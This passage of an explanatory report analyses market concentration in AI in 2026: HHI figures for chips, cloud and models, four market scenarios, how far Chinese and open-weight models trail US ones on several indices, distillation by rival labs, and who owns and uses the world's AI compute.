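The OECD calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic" and doesn't treat its own figures as proof of fragmentation. It expects the structural risks to competition to grow. For instance, a company that owns data centres and sells cloud services can cope better with higher energy costs and tighter credit than a lab that rents everything. Developers may also begin to offer their most capable models only to selected customers, which would favour large firms. *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (Küsters and Kullas, 2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that events since 2024 have confirmed many of the pair's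 early concerns about competition and that compute is still the most significant bottleneck.

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave compute out of their analysis. They agree that the markets for chips and cloud services look substantially more concentrated than the market for models, and they take no position on whether that will last.

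## The case that models are contested while chips and clouds are concentrated

A third view starts from Goldstein and Salib's concession about chips and cloud services. Its supporters think the layers of supply are moving in different directions, so there is no single answer to whether AI is consolidating. A customer may be able to choose among ten good models that all run on one company's chips. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that such variety can coexist with concentrated infrastructure. It recommends studying the whole network of dependencies between companies, not just the market for models.

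### What drives concentration at each layer

The OECD brief that counted 47 model developers also explains why each layer tends to have few suppliers and how a strong supplier could hold back its rivals. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates an HHI for several of the same layers, mostly from 2025 data. The table combines both sources.

| Layer | Why suppliers tend to be few | How a strong supplier could hold back rivals | HHI (Akimitsu) |
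|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Makers get better with practice, and nobody can expand output quickly | Serve its own divisions or biggest customers first | 2,030 to 10,000, depending on the step |
| Cloud | Owners can't recover the cost of a data centre if they leave the market | Bundle AI with other cloud services, or give favoured labs lower prices | 1,410 |
| Training data | Products with many users generate more data | Sign exclusive deals with owners of good data | No figure |
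| Models | Training is expensive, reputation matters, and AI can help to build better AI | Offer its best model only to chosen partners | 1,149 |
| Applications | Some products become more useful as more people join | Make its own product the default on a phone or in a browser | No figure |

Chips have a range of HHIs because Akimitsu measures several steps in making them. Three companies hold most of the market for chip-design software (an HHI of 2,030), and three make all the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip (4,174). TSMC does about 90% of advanced packaging, which joins the chip and its memory into one unit (8,100). Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits (10,000). Akimitsu gives no HHI for finished AI chips, but one firm sells about 86% of them, and that share alone adds about 7,396 (86²) to the HHI.

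The cloud figure fits the third view less well. An HHI of 1,410 is about what seven equal firms would produce. It is below the 1,800 threshold in the US merger guidelines and much closer to the figure for models than to those for memory or packaging. However, it measures revenue from all cloud services, and Akimitsu treats it only as a proxy for computing capacity. A better test would be the share of AI chips held by the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners.

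The figure for models is probably too low. It measures usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, when the largest developer had a 19% share. OpenRouter's customers switch unusually easily, and Demirer and colleagues found much higher concentration there within individual kinds of work.

A supplier without rivals can raise its price or refuse to sell. Akimitsu shows that the effect of a price rise depends on the input's share of the product's cost:

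percentage rise in the product's cost ≈ cost share × percentage rise in the input's price

China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal that some chips need. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a large price rise would barely matter, though a cut-off could stop production. Hardware, by contrast, is the largest part of the full cost of running models. If chips made up 60% of a lab's computing costs, a 10% rise in their price would raise those costs by 6%. A dominant chip company can therefore raise every lab's costs, even if the labs compete fiercely.

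### Four futures for the market

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) builds four scenarios based on how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. Gahntz is a senior fellow at Mozilla and writes mainly for European policymakers.

| | Little capital needed | A lot of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI | Brent Crude AI |
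| **Models differ in ways that matter** | Specialized Frontiers | Big AI |

In the *Generic AI* scenario, models become like medicines whose patents have expired. Training and running them gets much cheaper, more companies catch up, and profits move to applications and to companies that already reach many customers. Europe's lack of frontier labs would matter less, though Europe would still depend on foreign hardware and the hyperscalers' data centres. The nearly 80% fall in quality-adjusted prices since January 2024 and the four-month lag of the best open-weight models both fit this scenario. The market for models that do routine office work may already resemble it.

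*Brent Crude AI* compares frontier models to oil, which is expensive to drill for but much the same whoever pumps it. Only a few very rich companies can build these models, yet customers see little difference between them. The labs therefore struggle to charge high prices, so profits go to infrastructure providers, and application developers gain an opportunity. In March 2026, four developers were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard. The OECD reports that the five largest US technology companies made $400 billion in capital investments in 2025, and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

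In *Big AI*, each generation of models needs more compute, private data and capital than the last, and the extra spending keeps producing better models. Frontier labs earn oligopoly profits, while big technology companies can squeeze application developers by moving into their markets. According to Gahntz, the assumptions behind the labs' very high valuations hold only in this scenario. Google partly credited more compute for Gemini 4 Argon's score, which is evidence for the scenario. The OECD also worries about selective access, and cites Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos models to only some companies for cybersecurity reasons. That restriction is weaker evidence than it first appeared, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) announced a model of the same class for general use.

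In *Specialized Frontiers*, general-purpose models become largely interchangeable, but companies with private data and close ties to an industry keep a lasting lead in their own field. Gahntz considers this Europe's strongest scenario because of the continent's industrial base. It currently has the least support of the scenarios. Different models lead in different kinds of work on OpenRouter, but most of them come from general-purpose developers, and the usage figures don't show that private industrial data put them ahead.

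Brent Crude AI best fits the market for the most capable models in late 2026, while Generic AI best fits the market for anything last year's models can do. Both can hold at once because the capital needed depends on the quality customers want. Training costs keep falling, so many more companies can match last year's standard.

### Do chip and compute companies always win?

Gahntz sees a risk of excessive concentration in all four scenarios, though in different layers, and writes that "compute and chip providers always win". They would always have customers, since somebody has to run the models no matter who trains them, but it is less certain that they would always make money.

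International Business Times' *The AI Spending Boom Could Come At A Huge Cost* (2026) reports on a study which found that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to earn the study's assumed return. The study forecasts $3.6 trillion, about 42% of that. If the forecast is right, cloud companies could own indispensable infrastructure and still lose a great deal of money on it.

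Chip companies are safer, at least for a while, because they have already sold the chips in a half-empty data centre and the owner bears the loss. But that owner will order fewer chips next time, so a long slump would hurt chip companies too. Gahntz's claim is therefore stronger for chips than for clouds. Heavy losses could also make the cloud market more concentrated, if the strongest owners bought up the others as Wheeler fears.

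### Many companies, two countries

Model releases are much more concentrated by country than by organisation. Akimitsu counts 164 "frontier" models released in 2025, of which 79 came from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration was about 490 by organisation, while China and the United States alone contribute about 4,040 points to the index by country. The country index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026, but the latest figure is based on only 23 models. Counting 164 models in one year as "frontier" also stretches the term, so the data are better evidence of where developers are than of who leads.

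Valuable AI companies of all kinds are nearly as concentrated. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) counts 1,246 companies worth more than $500 million each, in 32 economies. Nearly 700 are in the United States, around 250 in China and 59 in the whole euro area. Most other economies specialise in a few layers: Taiwan, South Korea and Japan focus on chips and other hardware, while the euro area and Canada lean towards applications.

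A business in Brazil might therefore have several competing suppliers and still depend on decisions made in Washington or Beijing. Antitrust law can do little about that. As Akimitsu points out, a merger authority has no power over another country's refineries and can't create a second ASML. Governments use export controls and industrial policy instead.

### Cloud owners also build models

The third view assumes that the layers are separate enough for one to concentrate while another fragments. Vertical integration, where one company operates at several stages of a supply chain, makes this doubtful. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) found that the largest listed American AI companies each worked in about two of five layers in the early 2000s and now work in three or four. In the most recent years studied, these companies accounted for nearly 70% of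 AI companies' deals in the market for models. TSMC and ASML have stayed specialised, so integration mostly joins clouds to models and applications.

Integration can help customers. Suppose 100,000 people would use a free AI tutor, each dollar added to the monthly price loses 1,000 of them, and running costs are negligible. A monopolist that owns both the model and the app earns the most by charging $50, which brings in 50,000 subscribers. If separate monopolists own the two, the model owner does best by charging the app maker $50 per subscriber. The app maker adds its own margin and charges $75, so only 25,000 people subscribe. Economists call this double marginalisation. It is a smaller problem when several developers offer similar models, because none of them could charge the app maker $50.

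Integration also has a drawback, even for the company that integrates. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which a developer merges with the company that deploys its AI model. The merged firm no longer pays a licence fee, so it puts more effort into adapting the AI model to its needs. But it gives up the chance to switch to a newcomer's AI model that might be cheaper to adapt.

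Outsiders risk foreclosure, in which a supplier denies rivals an input or gives them worse terms. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) analyses a developer that sells access to its model while competing with its own customers in applications. The developer can disadvantage those customers without raising its price, for instance by giving them poorer service. It has less reason to do so when they can easily switch models, so competition among models also protects application makers. Labs have less protection from their cloud suppliers, because moving a training run that uses thousands of chips is much harder than changing the model behind an app.

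Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, looked for alliances in more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs. One cluster of closely linked organisations includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle and SoftBank, and another includes Anthropic, Amazon and Salesforce. There would be fewer independent suppliers than labs if these blocs were the real competitors, but the blocs are loose. About 55% of the links in the network run between clusters, and Anthropic had documented ties with Google in 44 of the 48 months studied. One report from April 2026 describes Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as "transactional, not exclusive".

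Cen and colleagues also conclude that the network is becoming more concentrated even as it grows, but their measures conflict. The busiest 10% of organisations have taken a growing share of the links since late 2023, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, has tended to fall. Both measures are based on reported relationships rather than sales, so neither shows whether the market is consolidating.

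### What would count against the third view

To be testable, the view that models are contested but chips and clouds are concentrated has to predict that several independent developers will stay close to the best model while a few companies continue to control chips and computing power. It would be wrong if one or two labs pulled ahead of the rest for a year or more, or if new chip designers took a large part of Nvidia's market. It would also be wrong if a cloud company used its control of computing power to keep an independent lab from competing at the frontier, because competition in models would then depend on who controls the cloud.

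None of this had happened by October 2026. The evidence for the third view is strong on chips, reasonably good on models and weakest on clouds, where the HHI is moderate and the owners also compete with the labs they supply.

### Where the three views disagree

Hardly anyone disputes that advanced chips come from very few companies. The three views differ on other points:

- How far do Chinese and open-weight models trail the best American ones, and is the gap growing?
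- Who has the computing power, and can a lab that rents it stay independent of the owner?
- Can a new lab still reach the frontier, or only one with a very rich backer?
- Do national computing programmes create new suppliers of AI, or mainly new customers for American vendors?
- Have developers outside the United States and China built models that people choose for their quality or price, rather than for where they come from?
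- Does revenue follow usage, or do two or three developers collect most of the money?
- Do governments open the market or close it? Export controls can cut off a competitor, or give it a reason to build its own chips.

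## How far Chinese and open-weight models trail the best US models

Estimates from 2026 put leading Chinese models one to eight months behind the best American ones. Most broad measures that adjust for task difficulty show a gap of five to eight months. The gap shrank until July, when the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. New models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google then widened it in November.

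### The Chinese developers near the front

At least seven Chinese developers had strong models in 2026. By 1 September Epoch AI had scored models from five of them on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A model's lag is the time between the American record passing its score and the model's release, assuming the record rises in a straight line between releases. Kimi K3, for example, came out on 16 July and scored 157.3. The American record rose from 156.2 on 5 February to 158.6 on 5 March, so by this method it passed 157.3 in mid-February, about five months before Kimi K3 came out.

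The table's last column gives newer scores on a different scale, version 5 of the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek's score dates from October and comes from Artificial Analysis (2026). The others date from early December and come from Huxiu's article on the widening gap, *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), and an essay by the AI entrepreneur 祁, *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026).

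| Developer | Best model on the ECI by 1 September | ECI | Months behind the US | Latest Intelligence Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July) | 157.3 | 5 | 47 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (August) | 156.4 | 6 | – |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, updated version (August) | 155.2 | 8 | 32 (V4.1 Flash) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (June) | 152.0 | 7 | 42 (GLM-5.4) |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 (June) | 147.8 | 11 to 12 | 47 (MiniMax-M4) |
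| Anthropic, for comparison | Claude Fable 5 (June) | 162.5 | 0 | 65 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The other two are ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and the phone maker Xiaomi. ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena in March. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was among the leading open-weight models until October.

The order among these companies changes quickly. MiniMax's best model was nearly a year behind the Americans in June, but by December its successor had the same score as Moonshot's best. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, wrote in December 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. A customer willing to use a Chinese model therefore has several suppliers, though all trail the American leaders.

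### What an eight-month lag means

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. The method comes from school exams. Item response theory uses a record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. The probability that a model succeeds at a task is

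p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, p is 50%. As θ rises further above δ, p approaches 100% but never reaches it.

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), simplify to e^(θ − δ). If you divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, δ cancels and leaves e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The abler model therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, whether easy or hard. CAISI reports ability in points, scaled so that 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460 points:

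3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 had about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 10 and 16.

Twelve times the odds does not mean twelve times as many solved tasks. The effect depends on how hard the task is:

| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
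|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 95% | 99.6% |

In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 look almost equal on easy tasks but not on harder ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

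CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, because its ability was similar to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months, because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. CAISI found V4 Pro weaker on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose questions are not public.

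CAISI belongs to a government that sees China as a rival, which is a reason to check its work. It committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to make sure it was running the model properly. Epoch AI's results also agree, with V4 Pro scoring 149.2 on the ECI, just under the 150.0 of GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. A more serious limitation is that the formula reduces each model's ability to a single number. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at programming gets a number in between, which may describe neither skill well.

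### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which made it by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Within a day, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third on its index with 57 points, behind Claude Fable 5 (60) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59). It also went straight to first place on a leaderboard where developers vote for the better of two web designs, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

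Many people concluded that China had caught up, or was about to. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) quoted Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, who said that American labs were "clearly worried", but it also warned that early benchmarks might overstate the model's performance. A week later, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap between Chinese and US models had narrowed from 9% in May to 6% in June. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

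In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) argued that they had not. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, none tested very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmark among them. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Using a preliminary ECI score, scaling01 estimated the overall lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months. Epoch AI's later score for Kimi K3 falls between the same two American models as the preliminary score, so it gives the same range.

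In preliminary results from July, British and American government testers also found Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the leading American models at cyber tasks, though stronger than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached the frontier in web design and some other kinds of programming. Overall it was still about five months behind, but that was an improvement. By the method used for the first table, Kimi K2 Thinking was about seven months behind when it came out in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 was six months behind in April 2026.

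### Why the estimates disagree

For Kimi K3 alone, scaling01 found a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis' index and three to four times that on the ECI. The estimates below also differ in what they compare and when.

| Estimate | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best US models | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and best US models on the ECI | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
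| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best US models on the Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Stanford HAI, March 2026 | ByteDance's and Anthropic's best models on Arena | 2.7% |

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between estimates of the lag. Developers can train for a public benchmark, either deliberately or by accident when its questions end up in their training data, but a private test is harder to prepare for. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose and by eight months on CAISI's.

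Old tests also understate differences between the best models. Once every good model scores above 90%, a large gap in ability moves the score by only a few points, as in the table of DeepSeek's and GPT-5.5's chances. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, in September because models had reached this point. A simple average of test scores doesn't account for this, but the ECI does, by estimating how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates models of similar ability.

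Stanford's figure depends on human votes, and the percentage is nearly meaningless because Arena's scale has no natural zero. It is the 39 points between Anthropic's model and ByteDance's, divided by ByteDance's 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, its predictions about votes would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 56 times in 100. That lead is small, but votes on everyday questions may not show which model is better at a week-long programming project. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) emphasises near-parity in its headline, but according to its summary, the gap had grown from only 0.4% in February 2025.

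The size of the gap also depends on the date, because labs release models in bursts. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April, it was 7.5 points behind the American record on the ECI. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 11 points. It had fallen to 5 points by the day Kimi K3 came out in July.

Published scores also leave out unreleased models. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. If American labs routinely use their models privately for six weeks and Chinese labs release theirs at once, the true lag is six weeks longer than the measured one. Chinese labs may also hold models back, so the difference could be smaller.

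All these lags are measured backwards, as how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. The follower may take longer than that to reach the leaders' present level, especially if the leaders' latest improvement was large. In July scaling01 estimated that the fastest-improving Chinese labs would match Mythos Preview's ability almost nine months after its April announcement, though Kimi K3 was only about five months behind by the backward measure. That forecast is much less certain than the backward measure because it depends on trends continuing.

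### Chinese and open-weight are different groups

Chinese and open-weight models are overlapping groups, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but OpenAI, Google, Amazon and France's Mistral have also published models with downloadable weights. Some Chinese models are closed, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, which Epoch AI lists as available only through the company's paid service.

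Whether a model is open-weight or closed matters to anyone worried about losing access. The developer of a closed model, whether in Hangzhou or San Francisco, can cut off a customer. Downloaded weights stay usable, though a licence may limit how a company uses them. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* notes that Moonshot's licence restricts some commercial uses. An American open-weight model gives customers more independence from its developer but doesn't reduce the hold that the US and China have on supply.

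Epoch AI puts the average lag behind the frontier at four months for open-weight models and seven months for Chinese models. These figures don't show that open-weight models are closer to the frontier, because they cover different periods. The Chinese average goes back to 2023, while the open-weight average starts in January 2026, when the best open-weight models were mostly Chinese.

Four months also looks rather low. The lag for open-weight models in the first half of 2026 was probably closer to six. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 ECI points a year since developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. At that rate, the average open-weight gap of 8 points is about seven months of progress. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 in April, a level that American models had passed five to six months earlier.

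### How a gap of 3 points became 18

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It ranked fourth among 215 models, with 55 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The older Kimi K3 scored 44 on the same version of the index, down from 57 in July, because Artificial Analysis had since made the index harder. Scores from different versions therefore can't be compared directly.

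Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with further training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits its improvement over K3 to much more reinforcement learning. The score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models carry out programming tasks through a command line, rose from 13% to 67% (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). On a test of research-level physics, the score rose only from 23% to 25%.

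Four days after the release, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index. The new version added tests of programming and scientific research, and 60% of the index is now based on questions or answers that are not public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell to 46, while the top score stayed at 58.

| Date | Version of the index | Top score | Best Chinese score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-July | 4 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
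| Late October, before the change | 4.3 | 58 | 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | 58 | 46 | 12 |
| Early December | 5 | 65 | 47 | 18 |

The gap grew by 15 points after late October, with 9 coming from changes to the tests and 6 from new models. The 9 points suggest that the gap had already been larger than the older index showed, at least for the kinds of work that version 5 tests. They are not evidence that Chinese models fell behind in the autumn.

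One possible explanation is that Chinese developers had been training for the older public tests. But Moonshot's own results confirm its model is weaker at science. On Terminal-Bench Science, where agents carry out research tasks on a computer, Moonshot reported 38% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 63% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 68% for GPT-6 Astra. 祁 thinks the new index is fairer because complex programming, long independent work and hard scientific problems now matter more than answering questions. For a business that mainly wants routine programming, the older index may still be the better guide.

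The change also shows how much an open-weight ranking can depend on one company's decision. On 27 October, Moonshot had not published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models anyone could download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot posted the weights on 4 November, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), and the top score among downloadable models rose by 14 points.

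American labs then released new models in November. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's new model 65 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62. By early December those three companies held the top ten places, and the best Chinese models were in twelfth. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) notes that these two models also lead the ECI.

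Six points in about six weeks could simply reflect the timing of model releases. The gap on the ECI grew by 3 points in three days in April and had more than closed again by July. But this gap may last longer. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese labs could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, a crackdown on distillation, and domestic chips that are still maturing. 祁 suspects that American labs are also gaining more from using their own models in research. If so, the gap should keep growing after the next round of Chinese releases.

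Chinese developers have offset their models' lower quality by charging less. In CAISI's spring tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable OpenAI model on five of seven benchmarks. That advantage has weakened. According to Huxiu, GLM-5.4 scores 42 at an average cost of $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 for $1.01. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had models that no other developer could match on both score and cost per task. A developer several months behind can still win customers if it is much cheaper, but it is harder to see why they would choose one that is both behind and more expensive, unless they want to run the model themselves.

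### Distillation and whether a follower can lead

American labs accuse some Chinese competitors of catching up partly through distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. Distillation originally meant training the weaker model on the probabilities that the stronger one assigns to every possible next word. A competitor with an ordinary paid account usually can't see those probabilities, but it can collect a large number of finished answers to train on, or have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work.

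According to scaling01, Anthropic has said several times that it traced such "distillation attacks" to Chinese labs. It is much less clear how much these attacks helped the labs. scaling01 found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index since about August to October 2025, despite having less computing power. Large-scale distillation could explain this, but so could several other factors, as scaling01 acknowledges. Following is easier than leading, the index used tests that are easy to train for, and the comparison picked out the two fastest-improving Chinese labs, which may just have been lucky.

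Moonshot instead attributes Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains to its own reinforcement learning. The results fit that account fairly well, because the largest gains came on tasks where a computer can check whether the work succeeded, and a lab can improve on those without training on another model's outputs. But a lab can use both methods, so the account doesn't rule out that Moonshot also trained on American models' outputs.

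A rival that only copied the leader's models would stay behind. Suppose the leader uses each new model privately for two months before releasing it, and the rival needs another three months to distil it. The rival is then at least five months behind, however efficient its engineers are. If the leader extends the private period to six months, the lag grows to nine.

A lab that trains on another model's outputs can surpass that model in some fields by adding its own training. Whether or not Moonshot began by copying, its Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 when Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index. Leading in every field would be much harder, because a lab that overtook everyone would have nobody left to copy and would have to rely on its own research and computing power.

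The number of independent suppliers depends partly on how much Chinese labs rely on American models' outputs. If they rely on them heavily, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could reduce the number of close rivals by restricting access. Restrictions would have little effect on labs that rely mostly on their own training. The present crackdown should eventually provide some evidence, but export controls are constraining the same labs at the same time, so a longer lag in 2027 would be hard to attribute to either one alone.

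## Who owns and uses the computing power

SpaceX owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and Anthropic rents all of it. A count of the world's AI computing power could attribute Colossus 1 to SpaceX, Anthropic or the United States, and the choice affects how concentrated computing power appears to be.

| Way of counting | Largest holders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, end of 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 71% |
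| Use, end of 2025 | Five American labs | about 38% |
| Location, chips delivered since 2022 | United States | 72% |

All three shares rest on Epoch AI's estimates, which draw on company accounts, customs records and the part of analysts' research that is public.

### Five companies own most of the chips

The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and Meta's at about a tenth. Epoch AI counts chips as owned by the company that controls them, even if outside investors own part of the data centre or a lender holds the chips as security.

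These shares give a better test of whether clouds are concentrated than Akimitsu's HHI of 1,410 for cloud revenue. If Google has 25%, Meta has 10% and the other three hyperscalers split their 36% equally, the five contribute

25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 1,157

An unequal split would raise that figure, but not above about 1,470 as long as Google remains the largest owner. Smaller owners hold the other 29% and would add fewer than 100 points if none of them had more than 3%. The concentration of AI chip ownership is therefore below the American threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

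A lab looking for chips to rent has less choice than this suggests. Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI made its estimates, and Google kept about half of its computing power for itself. Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave partly make up for this by renting out chips too.

The hyperscalers' share may not rise much further. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, it grew eightfold between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The five companies' share rose from 63% to 71% in that time, so they must have acquired about 72% of the new compute. Their share of the total will level off at about 72% unless they start to acquire a larger share of the compute added each year.

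### Five labs use over a third of the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals, and the last column is based on an assumed worldwide total of 16 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in operation.

| Lab | Compute used (million H100e) | Range | Share of the five labs' total | Share of world compute |
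|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 | | 100% | 38% |

The estimate of OpenAI's compute has the firmest basis, because the company has published the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts power into compute using the specifications of the Nvidia chips OpenAI probably had. Power grew between nine- and tenfold in two years. Compute grew faster, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more work per watt.

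The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither Google nor Meta discloses how it divides its chips. Google also rents chips to outsiders, and both companies use many to choose which feed content and advertisements people see. DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI, or much less.

The HHI for these labs depends on what counts as the market. If the five labs are the whole market, the shares in the fourth column give an HHI of about 2,200, the same as four or five equal firms. If the market is all the AI compute in operation, the five contribute only about 325 points:

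10.9² + 9.9² + 7.4² + 6.2² + 3.8² ≈ 325

The higher figure is more useful for judging who could train the next leading model, though it leaves out Chinese developers and the in-house labs at Amazon and Microsoft. Whether a newcomer could find chips at all is easier to judge from the lower figure. Over 60% of the world's AI compute was used for other purposes, such as recommending videos, running open-weight models or modelling proteins, and some of its owners would presumably rent it to a new lab at the right price.

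The 38% is also uncertain. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running, assuming that chips take three months to start work after delivery. If they take six months, 12 million were running and the five labs used about half of them. The estimates also leave out the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. Counting those would raise the five labs' share to about 43%.

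H100e compares chips only by peak arithmetic speed, but running a model for customers also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute grew 2.6-fold. A lab with the newest chips can therefore serve more customers than its H100e total suggests.

### Could two labs use 40% of the world's compute?

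OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI illustrates what could happen next with two labs that start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI had been doing, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

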